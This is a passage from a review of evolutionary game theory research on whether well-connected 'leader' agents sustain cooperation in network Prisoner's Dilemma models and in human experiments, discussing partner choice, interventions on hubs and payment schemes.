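The network that agents learn from can also differ from the one they play on. *Evolution of cooperation with temporal information* (2026) keeps the playing network constant and varies which partners agents can learn from. The critical ratio fell as this information was spread more unevenly, but when agents learned from everyone they played with, greater inequality raised the ratio. Having many partners and being well informed are thus separate advantages, which most of the earlier models gave to the same agents.

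### Hubs that spread news of a defection

In all but one of the models so far, agents revise their strategies without thinking about the future. Mordo, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Cooperation Under Network-Constrained Communication*, study rational players who cooperate because they expect to be punished if they defect. Each of the two players has an agent at each of n locations, and the two agents at a location play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. One pair plays per round, and the order of locations is random.

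Both players use the same plan. Their agents cooperate until one of them sees a defection, and then send an alarm to neighbouring locations, which pass it on. Any agent that has received the alarm defects. A player who defects therefore gains T instead of R until the news arrives, and gets P instead of R afterwards. Let τ be the longest time, in rounds, that an alarm can take to travel between two locations. Mordo and colleagues prove that full cooperation is an equilibrium if

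T ≤ R + (R − P) × (n − τ)(n − τ − 1) / [(2n − τ)(τ + 1)].

The table applies this to 100 locations with R = 3 and P = 1, assuming an alarm takes one round to cross each link.

| Communication network | Longest delay, τ | Highest T that meets the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate communication | 0 | 102 |
| Star | 2 | 35 |
| Ring | 50 | 3.6 |
| Line | 99 | 3 |

With Axelrod's value of T = 5, the star meets the condition but the ring does not. The condition holds for delays of up to 28 rounds. On a line, the alarm can arrive too late to punish anyone, and the condition would require T ≤ R, which is impossible in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

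Mordo and colleagues apply the result to scale-free networks, where hubs keep paths short. As these networks grow, the longest delay increases more slowly than the number of locations, so cooperation becomes easier to sustain. Hubs help here by relaying information. They do not need high payoffs, and no agent copies their strategies.

Short paths do not require hubs, though. In a random network where every location has the same small number of links, the longest path also grows much more slowly than the network. The condition depends only on the longest delay, so it is the same for a location at the centre as for one at the edge. Mordo and colleagues leave open how an agent's own position affects its incentive to cooperate.

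## Simulations with other rules for choosing partners

In the original model only defectors search for new partners, and a cooperator can't leave a defector. Later modellers let cooperators leave, which adds a second way for cooperation to last. Agents may keep cooperating because they copy well-connected cooperators, which is the claim about leaders, or because defectors lose their partners and the income from them. Either way cooperators can end up with more links than defectors, so the final network doesn't show which process sustained cooperation.

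A modeller can separate the effects of copying and partner choice by switching one of them off. If players never change strategy, cooperators can become central only through partner choice. Freezing the links once hubs have formed stops defectors from losing partners, so any further cooperation must come from copying. A modeller can also keep the rule for choosing partners and change only who copies whom.

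### Excluding defectors without leaders

In 2006 Jorge Pacheco, Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak proposed active linking, a model in which links form and break at rates that depend on the two agents' strategies. *Enabling Imitation-Based Cooperation in Dynamic Social Networks* (Bara, Turrini and Andrighetto, 2022) restates the model's equations. If one type of pair forms links at rate a and breaks them at rate d, the share of those pairs that are linked settles at a/(a + d). The rates below are illustrative.

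| Pair | Rate of forming | Rate of breaking | Share with a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 1 | 0.25 | 80% |
| Cooperator and defector | 1 | 1.5 | 40% |
| Two defectors | 1 | 4 | 20% |

Suppose links settle long before anyone changes strategy, and a fraction f of a large population cooperates. With Axelrod's payoffs, a cooperator earns 0.8 × 3f = 2.4f per potential partner, and a defector earns 0.4 × 5f + 0.2 × (1 − f). The defector earns less when more than a third of the population cooperates. Cooperators can then spread, even though none of them has many more links than the others and so none is a leader.

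In this example a cooperator has twice as many links as a defector, but the same proportion of its partners cooperate. Its advantage therefore comes entirely from having more links. If agents compared average payoffs, defectors would do better at every value of f.

Cooperators can also cut defectors off completely. Lee, Malik and Mucha (2017), in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games coevolving on adaptive networks*, studied a model that repeatedly picks a link between a cooperator and a defector. With probability w, the two compare payoffs and one copies the other. Otherwise the cooperator drops the defector and links to a random agent outside its neighbourhood. The process stops when no mixed links remain, and by then the network has split into separate groups of cooperators and defectors. Cooperators then have no defector neighbours to copy, however high the defectors' payoffs are.

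At w = 0, there would be no copying. The cooperators would still escape, but their share of the population would not change. Exclusion can protect existing cooperators without converting any defectors, so any rise in cooperation in this model depends on copying before the split. Finding out whether leaders contributed to the rise would require recording which cooperators the converted defectors had copied and how many links those cooperators had.

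### How fast links have to change

In *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006) let both cooperators and defectors try to leave defecting partners, so an agent never loses a link while it cooperates. When only agent A wants to leave agent B, A's chance of success rises with its accumulated payoff relative to B's, following the same noisy comparison that many models use for copying. If A succeeds, it keeps its end of the link and moves the other end to a random neighbour of B. A link between two defectors always moves, and the same comparison determines which of them keeps it.

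The simulations had 1,000 agents with 30 links each, and half the agents cooperated at the start. The hardest case was T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1, a donation game with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2. On a fixed regular network with 30 links per agent, the ratio would have to be above 30 to satisfy the rule b/c > k.

The outcome depended on W, the number of link revisions per strategy revision. Defectors took over when W was small, but cooperators eliminated them when W was above a threshold of about 4. This threshold was higher in denser networks, where agents have more links to correct.

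All agents began with the same degree, but rewiring soon made degrees unequal. At W = 0.5 they still clustered around a typical value, while at W above about 3 the distribution was much broader. The largest hubs appeared near the threshold. Santos and colleagues explain that few cooperators survive there, so the links that agents move away from defectors go to these few. With faster rewiring, more cooperators survive and the links are spread among them, so the hubs are smaller.

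Hubs appear when cooperators can leave, but cooperation is most secure at speeds above the one where hubs are largest. This counts against the idea that bigger leaders make cooperation more secure. Leaders could still help sustain it, because degrees remained unequal above the threshold.

A hub's high payoff also had little effect on whether others copied it in these simulations, because the noise, K, was 200. Suppose a defector has 15 cooperating neighbours and a payoff of 30. If it compares itself with a hub that earns 100, it copies the hub with probability 59%. If it compares itself with an ordinary cooperator that has 15 cooperating and 15 defecting neighbours, and so a payoff of zero, the probability is still 46%. When Santos and colleagues made payoffs matter even less, the threshold fell.

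The researchers did not freeze the links partway through a run or record which agents others copied. Freezing a network at W = 4, just after its hubs had formed, would test whether the hubs could keep spreading cooperation without further exclusion.

*The evolution of prompt reaction to adverse ties* (Van Segbroeck, Santos and colleagues, 2008) came closer to separating the two explanations. It used the same kind of model at W = 2.5 and set the willingness to leave separately for each strategy. Cooperation survived higher temptations when only cooperators could leave than when everyone could. Cooperation did worse when only defectors could leave, but still better than on a fixed network.

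The copying rule was the same throughout, so the gain from letting cooperators leave is good evidence for exclusion. But exclusion by cooperators can't explain why defector-only rewiring beat the fixed network, because only links between two defectors moved in that case, as in the original model. Van Segbroeck and colleagues attribute the improvement to unequal degrees, which would make hubs part of the explanation again. They did not test this, for example by averaging payoffs over links.

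### A cooperative core without a leader

Bara and colleagues ran simulations in which cooperators were as popular as possible. At each step, the model picks a random ordered pair of agents. The first agent links to the second if the second cooperates, and drops any existing link if the second defects. Agents don't need each other's consent to make or drop links.

They first kept every strategy fixed. Two cooperators then always end up linked, and two defectors never do. A cooperator and a defector are linked half the time, because the cooperator keeps breaking the link and the defector keeps restoring it. With 15 cooperators and 5 defectors, a cooperator averages 16.5 links and a defector 7.5. The cooperators form a dense core with the defectors loosely attached to it, whatever network the simulation starts from.

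As in the population Skyrms studied, the cooperators' central position comes entirely from partner choice. The core also has no obvious leader, because its members all have about the same number of links.

Cooperators in the core also earn less than defectors. In these simulations, a cooperator pays 50 per neighbour to give each one 100. Once the network has settled, a cooperator receives 1,400 from the other 14 cooperators and pays 825, for a net 575. A defector receives 750 and pays nothing. With this mix of strategies, cooperators would earn more than defectors only if the benefit-to-cost ratio were above about 2.5.

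When Bara and colleagues then let agents copy richer partners, defection took over for most starting networks unless strategies changed much more slowly than links. Faster rewiring could not exclude defectors more effectively, because they could always link to cooperators again.

### Does faster rewiring always help?

Some modellers have found, as Santos and colleagues did, that rewiring secures cooperation once it is faster than a threshold speed. Others have found that an intermediate speed is best for cooperation. Bara and colleagues argue that both findings can be correct under different assumptions, and that some thresholds appear only because the simulations stop too early.

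In Bara and colleagues' own simulations, some cooperation survived when strategies changed at least ten times more slowly than links. But at that speed, only about half the possible imitations had taken place when the run ended, so many of the remaining cooperators had not had a chance to switch. They expect this threshold to disappear if the runs continue indefinitely.

This objection is weaker against Santos and colleagues, who let each run continue until one strategy had taken over or 10⁸ generations had passed. Their rewiring rule also differed in that a defector could not restore a link that a cooperator had moved, and the total number of links stayed constant.

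The starting network can reverse the effect of how fast links change. In one version, the 15 cooperators began fully linked to one another, with the defectors isolated. When links changed slowly, the few defectors that reached this group usually copied its members. When links changed faster, defectors arrived quickly enough to convert cooperators instead. Cooperation was therefore lowest at intermediate speeds, and it recovered at the highest speeds only because strategies hardly had time to change.

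The copying rule also mattered. Under one rule, which ignored payoffs, a cooperator defected if more than 20% of its neighbours did, and a defector cooperated if more than 80% did. On networks that already had hubs, some cooperation survived at every speed when the cooperators began in the best-connected positions, but not when they began in random ones. With 15 cooperators among the 20 agents, the first arrangement also put all the defectors in the five least-connected positions, so the result is not clear evidence that central cooperators help. When cooperators instead tolerated up to half their neighbours defecting, cooperation did well at every speed.

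### Choosing partners by reputation

A record of past behaviour can help agents avoid defectors and find cooperators. In *Reputation-Based Partner Choice Promotes Cooperation in Social Networks* (Fu, Hauert and colleagues, 2008), an agent drops its partner with the lowest reputation, then links either to the most reputable of its partners' partners or to a random member of the population. Agents also copy their partners' strategies.

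Cooperation could prevail, but agents had to switch partners more often when the temptation to defect was higher or the network was denser, much as in Santos and colleagues' model. Cooperation did much worse without reputation. That comparison doesn't separate the two explanations, because without reputation agents find it harder both to identify defectors and to gather around good cooperators.

They also made a more useful comparison, in which cooperation was higher when agents chose new partners more often from among their partners' partners and less often at random. The rule for dropping a partner was the same, so the difference must begin with where the new links went. The new links may have helped by reaching cooperators more reliably, or by giving a few cooperators very many links. If each agent looking for a partner could link to any of its partners' partners with a good reputation,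 instead of the one with the best, this would keep most of the first benefit while spreading the links more widely.

Leaders of a sort form under such rules. Du and Fu (2011), in *Partner Selection Shapes the Strategic and Topological Evolution of Cooperation*, found that reputation-based choice gave a few successful agents many partners, most of which had few links themselves. They describe these hubs as influencing the agents around them, and attribute cooperation to a feedback in which good reputations attract partners and well-connected agents gain still more. This feedback includes both partner choice and copying, and one could test the role of copying by letting hubs keep their links while forbidding other agents to copy them.

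### Gaining links by being copied

In *Making new connections towards cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma game* (Szolnoki, Perc and Danku, 2008), agents gain links but never lose them, so exclusion plays no part. The agents start on a square lattice with four neighbours each. A randomly chosen agent may pass its strategy to a poorer neighbour, with a probability that grows with the payoff gap. Each time it succeeds, it gains a link to one of its neighbours' neighbours. Agents stop gaining links as soon as any one of them reaches a set maximum degree.

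At T = 1.24, cooperation died out on the original lattice, but with a maximum of 50 links, 66% of the agents cooperated. Some cooperators survived until T was nearly 1.5, compared with 1.115 on the lattice.

Successful defectors gain links too. At first this helps them, and cooperation falls slightly faster than on the lattice. But, as on fixed networks, a defector earns less after converting its neighbours, while a cooperator earns more. The degree distribution is roughly exponential, as in the original model, and cooperators take over the best-connected positions.

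Cooperation was highest when the maximum number of links was between 50 and 70. With a maximum of 200, there were fewer hubs and their neighbourhoods no longer overlapped, so a defecting hub could last a long time without meeting a stronger cooperating one. Szolnoki and colleagues counted how often influential agents copied one another, and found that this frequency rose and fell with cooperation as they varied the maximum. This is only a correlation, since a higher maximum also changes how many links other agents have, but it is consistent with the finding that cooperation disappears on fixed scale-free networks when modellers remove the links between hubs.

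Since defectors keep all their partners, cooperation here must depend on copying. Among these partner-choice models, this is the strongest evidence that leaders sustain cooperation, but it doesn't show whether the hubs had to cooperate to become hubs. Szolnoki and colleagues could have tested this by assigning new random strategies to the players on a finished network and checking whether cooperation returned.

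### Changing who copies whom

*Effects of updating rules on the coevolving prisoner's dilemma* (Takesue, 2017) compares copying with exclusion most directly. The 1,000 agents start with eight links each, and only links between two defectors can move. One of the two, chosen at random, drops the other and links to a random agent. Takesue kept this rule and varied the direction of copying. The table gives the outcome at T = 1.3 when half of all events were link revisions, and the outcome with rewiring when payoffs did not affect copying.

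| Who may copy whom | Payoffs matter (K = 1) | Payoffs have no effect |
|---|---|---|
| A random agent may copy a random neighbour | Full cooperation | Full cooperation |
| One end of a random link may copy the other | Moderate cooperation | Neither strategy favoured |
| A random neighbour may copy the random agent | Mostly defection | Defection favoured |

Without rewiring, when every agent had the same number of links, the three rules gave the same level of cooperation. The differences arise because rewiring gives cooperators more links. Suppose a cooperator has 16 links to agents with eight links each. The model picks this cooperator as somebody's neighbour twice as often as it picks it as the random agent. Under the first rule, others therefore have twice as many chances to copy the cooperator as it has to copy someone else. Under the last rule the ratio is reversed, so having many links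 makes the cooperator more likely to change strategy.

Defectors lost partners through the same rewiring rule in all three cases, but the outcome ranged from full cooperation to mostly defection, so this loss was not enough to sustain cooperation. It did help cooperators become better connected, and under the first rule these connections gave them more influence. Random copying favours neither strategy on a fixed network, but here cooperators hold more of the links.

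Takesue also followed the best-connected agents over time. At T = 1.3, agents with many links were more likely to cooperate at step 10,000 under all three rules, though this tendency was weakest under the last rule. By step 20,000, the tendency was still clear under the first rule but had become unstable under the last. Cooperators can thus be central for a while but unable to keep that position or spread cooperation from it.

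Full cooperation arose even when payoffs had no effect, which also weakens the usual explanation that agents copy leaders because leaders are rich. Here agents copy well-connected cooperators because they meet those cooperators more often. The same process probably contributed to the results of Santos and colleagues, who used the first rule and made payoffs matter very little. Szolnoki and colleagues used the last rule, but their agents never copied a poorer neighbour, which protects a rich hub however often the model picks it. Takesue likewise found that the last rule supports cooperation only when payoffs strongly affect copying.

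The best speed of rewiring also depended on the direction of copying. Faster rewiring helped cooperation under the first rule. Very fast rewiring reduced cooperation under the last rule at T = 1.05. Extremely fast rewiring also reduced it under the middle rule at T = 1.3, probably because defectors found new cooperators to exploit so quickly.

Takesue warns against treating these results as a test of the original model, where all agents update at the same time and each copies its richest neighbour. The results also provide little evidence about the stronger kind of exclusion in which cooperators leave defectors, because only defectors could drop partners.

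*Injecting complexity in simulation models* studies the stronger kind with a model based on data from 95 students, separately varying how strongly agents prefer cooperative partners and how strongly their partners influence them. Cooperation increased most when both were strong. The cooperators then formed dense local clusters, in which they encouraged one another to keep cooperating and had little contact with defectors. In such a cluster, many partners can influence an agent at once, even if no agent has an exceptional number of links.

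## Simulations that intervene on the hubs

Modellers can test whether hubs make others cooperate by changing the hubs and watching the rest of the population. They can force a leader to defect, for example. On networks that already contain hubs, modellers have also deleted the hubs, started them as cooperators, changed how they revise their strategies and rewarded them for cooperating.

These results are hard to interpret without a comparison run in which the same number of randomly chosen agents always cooperate. In a Barabási–Albert network of 5,000 agents with a mean degree of 4, the 150 best-connected agents have roughly 27 links each, or about 4,100 in total. Suppose a modeller makes all 150 cooperate permanently, and cooperation rises among the other agents. Any 150 committed cooperators might have had the same effect.

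However, 150 random agents have only about 600 links. If the hubs do better, it may simply be because they play with more neighbours. A fairer test would commit about 1,000 random agents, who together have roughly as many links as the 150 hubs. If the hubs still do better, concentrating the links in a few agents must matter. If they do better only against an equal number of random agents, hubs are still the best agents to recruit, provided that all agents are equally easy to recruit.

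### Deleting hubs

Perc (2009), in *Evolution of cooperation on scale-free networks subject to error and attack*, used a network of this size and type, with accumulated payoffs and R = 1, P = S = 0. Deleting up to 6% of the agents at random, along with their links, had almost no effect on cooperation at any T between 1 and 2. Deleting the best-connected agents reduced cooperation far more, especially when T was high. At T = 2, deleting the top 3% (150 agents) reduced the number of cooperators by 87%.

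Deleting hubs removes far more links than deleting a comparable number of random agents. By a rough estimate, deleting the 150 hubs removes about a third of all links, while deleting 150 random agents removes 6%. Perc would have had to delete nearly a fifth of the agents at random to remove as many links.

Deleting hubs also makes the remaining degrees more equal and breaks up the network. Perc attributes the fall in cooperation to the more equal degrees, and notes that the greatest damage came around the point where the network splits into isolated parts, after about 2.8% of the agents were deleted.

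The deletions apparently came before play began, so they removed well-connected positions regardless of how the agents there would have played. The result shows that cooperation at high T depends on having hubs, but not that those hubs must cooperate. To test whether hubs have to cooperate, a modeller could let the population settle and then compare deleting a cooperating hub with making it defect.

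### Starting with cooperators on the hubs

Starting with cooperators on the hubs makes cooperation more robust, but perhaps only because hubs are linked to one another. *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks* (Kleineberg, 2017) helps to test this. In simulated networks of 20,000 agents with T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, Kleineberg varied which half of the agents started as cooperators.

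Very little cooperation survived when a random half of the population started as cooperators. The result was the same when the initial cooperators formed a connected group, so links between cooperators were not enough to sustain cooperation. When Kleineberg instead chose the initial cooperators by favouring agents in proportion to their degree, cooperation became widespread, but only if degrees were unequal enough. On less unequal networks, including some scale-free ones, defectors took over even though they started with fewer of the hubs.

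On those networks, cooperators did better as a "metric cluster", a group of similar agents that tend to be linked to one another and have few links to the rest. When a cluster of cooperators made up half the starting population, the final level of cooperation in large networks was close to 50%. The cluster protected existing cooperators but converted few defectors.

Two real networks showed the same contrast. On a map of Internet connections, at some payoffs, cooperation stayed above 30% only if it started on the hubs. On a network of scientific co-authors, there were no such payoffs, but at some payoffs only starting in the metric cluster kept cooperation above 30%.

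Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games*, extended the question to games with two or three players. Each of 2,400 agents played an average of six two-player games and two three-player games, and added up its payoffs. At the start, 5% of the agents cooperated. Full cooperation appeared at a much lower benefit-to-cost ratio when the initial cooperators were hubs than when they were the least-connected agents.

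This comparison probably overstates the advantage of hubs over a random choice, because starting with the least-connected agents was worse than having no network structure. The two-player game also stops being a Prisoner's Dilemma when the benefit-to-cost ratio is above 2, because a cooperator gets back half the benefit it creates and so gains by cooperating even if the other player defects.

*Evolutionary game selection creates cooperative environments* (Sadekar, Civilini and colleagues, 2023) reports a more dramatic result. Starting with just three cooperators, all on hubs, about 80% of 2,500 agents ended up cooperating. But agents in this model also copy each other's payoffs, so the game can become one that rewards cooperation. The paper does not compare this result with starting from three random cooperators. Cooperation was also very high on networks where the best-connected agents averaged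 about 20 links instead of 150, so exceptionally large hubs may not have been necessary.

### Agents that always cooperate

Cardillo and Masuda (2019), in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, studied committed cooperators, which never switch to defection, unlike agents that only start as cooperators. They placed them at random among 1,000 agents with a mean degree of 6, started all the other agents as defectors, and measured cooperation only among those other agents. T was 1.5 and S was apparently −0.5.

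With accumulated payoffs, cooperation on Barabási–Albert networks rose considerably once more than about 25% of the agents were committed. Cooperation did not rise comparably on random networks or on networks whose nodes all had the same degree. The Barabási–Albert result changed when Cardillo and Masuda used average payoffs.

The payoffs help to explain why so many committed agents were needed. Suppose a committed hub has 100 neighbours, all of them defectors with no other cooperating neighbour. The hub earns −50 and each neighbour earns 1.5, so the neighbours have no reason to copy it. The hub earns more than such a defector only once 35 of its neighbours cooperate. An agent with six links needs four of its neighbours, or two-thirds, to cooperate. Hubs therefore need a smaller proportion of cooperating neighbours, but a lone committed hub mostly benefits defectors.

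This makes it hard to predict what would happen if all the committed agents were hubs. They would reach more neighbours and support one another through their links, but a few of them might still earn too little for others to copy them. Cardillo and Masuda suggest, based on research on how groups reach consensus, that targeted placement could reduce the number needed, but they tested only random placement.

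*Discriminatory or Samaritan* (2023) placed AI agents, which always cooperated, at random on a square lattice and a Barabási–Albert network, both with a mean degree of 4. The results were similar on both. The agents greatly increased cooperation when payoffs had little effect on copying, but only slightly when the effect was strong. Because the placement did not favour hubs, this study also leaves open whether well-connected cooperators sustain cooperation. *NetworkGames* (2025) did put cooperative language-model agents on hubs, but compared them with a uniform population.

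*Facilitators on networks reveal the optimal interplay between information exchange and reciprocity* (2014) studied committed agents that treat each neighbour as that neighbour treats others and whose strategy nobody copies. On scale-free networks, these agents had a larger effect when placed at random than when placed on nodes with few or a moderate number of links, presumably because random placement put some of them on hubs.

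### Hubs that keep their strategy

Hubs that update their strategies slowly can support cooperation under weak selection. In *Doubly heterogeneous networks facilitate the emergence of collective cooperation* (2023), Meng and colleagues searched numerically for the updating rates that gave the lowest critical benefit-to-cost ratio. In the best solutions, hubs revised their strategies least often.

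*Leaders should be more persistent in evolutionary social dilemmas* (2018) compared four ways of choosing which agents would be reluctant to change strategy. These persistent agents were either hubs, agents with few links, agents chosen at random, or agents with high "collective influence", a measure that depends on both an agent's own links and how well connected the agents around it are. Cooperation was high on every type of network tested when the persistent agents were hubs. When agents with few links were persistent and hubs changed often, persistence did not help cooperation and could reduce it.

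The persistent hubs could keep defecting as well as cooperating. Persistence probably helps cooperators more, because only a cooperating hub gains when its neighbours copy it. The comparison with randomly chosen agents shows that it matters who is persistent, but hubs also have more neighbours who could copy them while they keep the same strategy.

*Strategy evolution on networks under payoff uncertainty and risk preference* (2026) instead changed how agents respond to uncertain payoffs. Risk-averse hubs promoted cooperation, and the risk preferences of hubs mattered more than those of other agents. But when agents were ranked by betweenness rather than degree, those with low betweenness had the stronger effect, so the result for degree does not hold for every measure of centrality.

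### Hubs that copy the majority

In Szolnoki and Perc's *Leaders should not be conformists in evolutionary social dilemmas* (2016), "conformist" means an agent that copies the majority of its neighbours, regardless of payoffs. If n of an agent's k neighbours share its strategy, it switches with probability

1 / (1 + exp[(n − k/2)/K]),

with K = 0.1. A cooperating hub with 49 cooperating and 51 defecting neighbours will almost certainly defect, even if it earns more than any of them. The remaining agents compare average payoffs with a random neighbour.

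Szolnoki and Perc simulated scale-free and random networks of 10,000 agents, varying how many agents copied the majority and which agents did so. Cooperation was highest when the majority-copiers were mostly agents with few links, lower when they were chosen at random, and lowest when they were mostly hubs.

Their explanation is that a hub that responds to payoffs can find a more successful strategy, and its majority-copying neighbours then adopt it together. This creates large groups that each play a single strategy, and the cooperative groups earn more. A majority-copying hub instead switches only when most of its neighbours play the other strategy, and each neighbour has too little influence to change the majority.

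Szolnoki and Perc found the same pattern on a square lattice, where every agent has four links but some are much better at passing on their strategy. Cooperation was higher when the less influential agents copied the majority. This comparison holds the number of links constant, but its influential agents are not hubs. Szolnoki and Perc also report that the conclusion holds with accumulated payoffs.

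### Paying cooperators by degree

An outside institution could pay hubs to cooperate, but the payment needed may rise with the number of links. Suppose T = 1.8 and two linked hubs, a cooperator and a defector, each have 50 cooperating neighbours. The cooperator earns 50 and the defector 90, so the institution must pay the cooperator more than 40 to out-earn the defector. For agents with two cooperating neighbours each, the difference is only 1.6, so the same 40 could close the gap for 25 of them. Paying the hub is then worthwhile only if its cooperation spreads further than that of the 25 smaller agents combined.

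In *Optimal distribution of incentives for public cooperation in heterogeneous interaction environments*, Chen and Perc (2014) tested how to divide a fixed budget for rewarding cooperators in a public goods game on Barabási–Albert networks. Every agent is the centre of one group, made up of itself and its neighbours. Each cooperator contributes 1 to a group fund, and all members share r times the total equally. Each group also has a reward budget proportional to its size. A cooperator with k links receives a share of this budget proportional to k^α, so hubs get more when α is positive and less when it is negative.

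Suppose a group with a budget of 2.5 consists of five cooperators: a hub with 40 links and four agents with four links each. When α = 0, the budget is shared equally and each gets 0.5. When α = 1, the hub gets about 1.8 and the others about 0.18 each. Equal sharing still favours hubs overall, because this hub belongs to 41 groups and each of the others belongs to only five. If everyone cooperates, the hub receives about eight times as much in total as each of the others.

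With r = 1, accumulated payoffs and a moderate budget, equal sharing led to full cooperation. Giving hubs a larger share left some defectors, because cooperators with few links received too little. With r = 2, favouring hubs worked best. Cooperators took over the hubs first and then spread to the rest of the network. The pattern was broadly the same for average payoffs.

Chen and Perc also used the budget to fine defectors. With r = 1 and accumulated payoffs, concentrating the fines on hubs led to total defection, whereas equal fines led to full cooperation. When the fines were concentrated on hubs, agents with few links could defect almost without penalty. Defection spread from them to the hubs, which had low payoffs because of the fines and the cost of contributing. With r = 2, heavier fines for hubs worked better. With average payoffs and r = 3, lighter fines for hubs were best over a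 narrow range of budgets.

Cimpeanu, Santos and Han (2023), in *Does Spending More Always Ensure Higher Cooperation?*, studied payments to cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with T = 1.8 and accumulated payoffs. They compared paying cooperators with enough links, paying cooperators with few enough cooperating neighbours, and paying all cooperators whenever cooperation in the population fell below a set level. They ran the simulations on Barabási–Albert networks and on scale-free networks with more clustering, using both imitate-the-best and a noisier copying rule.

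Small payments to many cooperators could reduce cooperation. These payments let isolated cooperators survive among defectors, who exploited them and then spread, sometimes in repeated cycles. Under imitate-the-best, paying only hubs avoided this problem, but the payments had to be very large. On Barabási–Albert networks, they did little to raise cooperation because hubs already supported a good deal of it.

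Near-full cooperation required large payments to cooperators throughout the network, including those with few links. Choosing which cooperators to pay based on their neighbours' behaviour could achieve more for less money, but a poorly chosen payment or threshold could also do the most harm. On highly clustered networks, combining this method with a rule that excluded the least-connected agents cost less than using either alone.

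### The missing comparisons

| Study | Intervention | Equal number of random agents? | Equal number of links? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perc | Delete hubs | Yes | No |
| Kleineberg | Start with cooperators on hubs | Yes | No |
| Llabrés and colleagues | Start with cooperators on hubs | No, least-connected agents instead | No |
| Sadekar and colleagues | Start with cooperators on hubs | No | No |
| Cardillo and Masuda | Commit random agents | No hub group | No |
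| *Leaders should be more persistent in evolutionary social dilemmas* | Make hubs persistent | Yes | No |
| Szolnoki and Perc | Make hubs copy the majority | Yes | Only on the lattice, without hubs |
| Chen and Perc | Change hubs' share of rewards or fines | No, same group budget instead | No |
| Cimpeanu and colleagues | Pay cooperating hubs | No, other payment schemes instead | No |

None of these studies compares committed cooperators on hubs with the same number placed at random, which would be the most direct test of whether a hub's cooperation makes others cooperate. The equal-links comparison is also missing for hubs, and its result would probably depend on how agents count payoffs.

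Suppose R = 1, S = 0 and T = 1.75, and a committed hub has 100 links, 40 of them to cooperators. The hub earns 40 in total, far more than a defector that earns 1.75 from exploiting it. If the 100 links are instead split evenly among 25 committed agents, and 40% of their neighbours cooperate, these agents earn 1.6 each on average, slightly less than the defector. Concentrating the links in one agent therefore makes its strategy more attractive to copy. If payoffs are divided by the number of links, the hub loses this advantage, because it and the smaller agents both average 0.4.

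## Experiments with people on fixed networks

Simulated leaders have influence because the modeller makes other agents copy richer neighbours. Experiments can test whether people also copy richer neighbours. On a fixed network, the experimenter can assign positions at random, so generous people are no more likely than selfish ones to end up at the centre.

A well-connected person can affect cooperation by setting an example that others follow, as the simulated leaders do. They can also be a bridge, whose departure would cut other people off from one another, or an enforcer, who can punish cheats or harm their reputation. The main experiments on bridges and enforcers, and the best experiment on setting an example, used games other than the Prisoner's Dilemma.

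### More than 600 players on each network

*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reports the largest test, in which 1,229 pupils aged 17 and 18 played online from 42 schools in the Spanish region of Aragón on 20 December 2011. Of these, 625 played on a 25-by-25 lattice, where everyone had four neighbours, and the other 604 played on a network with hubs, where the number of neighbours ranged from 2 to 16. In each round, a player chose one move and played it against every neighbour. The payoffs were R = 7, T = 10 and P = S = 0, a weak Prisoner's Dilemma in which T is 1.43 times R. Most agents cooperated at that temptation in Santos and Pacheco's simulations on scale-free networks.

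People behaved differently. On both networks, cooperation began at about 60%, soon dropped to about 40% and then declined slowly to about 30% over 51 rounds. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (Realpe-Gómez, Andrighetto and colleagues, 2016) puts the final level at around 35% for the 625 players. Cooperation over time was nearly identical on the two networks, and so was the spread of individual behaviour. A few people cooperated in more than 70% of rounds, a sizeable group in fewer than 20%, and most in between.

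The same pupils then played 59 more rounds in which their neighbours changed each round. Cooperation was low from the start of this stage, but the stage always came second, when players had already seen cooperation decline, so it is a poor test of whether fixed neighbours help. The comparison between the lattice and the network with hubs is sounder because pupils were assigned to the networks at random.

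Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found no significant relationship between how many links players had and how much they cooperated, although among players with few links, cooperation may have fallen slightly as the number of links rose. They warn that there were too few hubs for precise estimates. The formula they used to generate the network implies that about 57% of the players had two links and only about 17 players had ten or more. The best-connected player had about five times the average number of links, whereas the best-connected agent in a Barabási–Albert network of 10,000 agents has about 50 times the average. The experiment would probably have revealed a large difference between players with two links and players with four, but it could easily have missed an effect confined to hubs.

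The earnings display also put hubs at a disadvantage. To stop players from working out how many links their neighbours had, the software divided each neighbour's earnings by that neighbour's number of links and multiplied the result by the viewer's own number. Suppose a player with two links is connected to a cooperating hub with 16 links, eight of them to cooperators, and to a defector with two links, both to cooperators. The hub earns 56 and the defector 20, but the player sees 7 for the hub and 20 for the defector. In most of the simulations where hubs sustained cooperation, agents compared total payoffs, which the human players never saw.

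### What people responded to

Players did not copy neighbours who appeared to be doing well, so the display matters less than it would if they had. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that the payoff differences a player saw did not predict the player's next move. The player's own last move did predict it, and so did the share of neighbours who had cooperated, but only for players who had just cooperated themselves. The table gives the chance of cooperating in the next round, calculated from the straight lines the researchers fitted to the data.

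| Player's last move | Lattice, no neighbours cooperated | Lattice, all cooperated | Network with hubs, no neighbours cooperated | Network with hubs, all cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 46% | 58% | 48% | 60% |
| Defected | 35% | 20% | 31% | 28% |

Conditional cooperation means cooperating more when others do. Researchers call this version "moody" because it also depends on what the player has just done. Players who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again when more of their neighbours had cooperated. Players who had just defected were not, and on the lattice they became less likely to cooperate. The responses in the table are weaker than in the rule from the earlier experiment described above, partly because these averages include people who cooperated or defected almost regardless of their neighbours.

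Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues had used that earlier rule in simulations to predict that the network would not affect average cooperation. But the rule does not predict the slow decline in cooperation after the first few rounds, which they attribute to conditional cooperators who gradually gave up and became defectors.

A hub has some influence under such a rule, but much less than in the leader model. Suppose a player on the network with hubs has two links, one of them to a hub. If the fitted lines reflect cause and effect, the hub's switch from defection to cooperation makes this player about 6 percentage points more likely to cooperate if they cooperated in the previous round, and about 1 point less likely if they defected. A hub with 16 such neighbours, half of whom had just cooperated, would gain an average of 0.4 cooperators in the next round. Under imitate-the-best, all 16 would copy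 the hub if it was the richest agent they could see.

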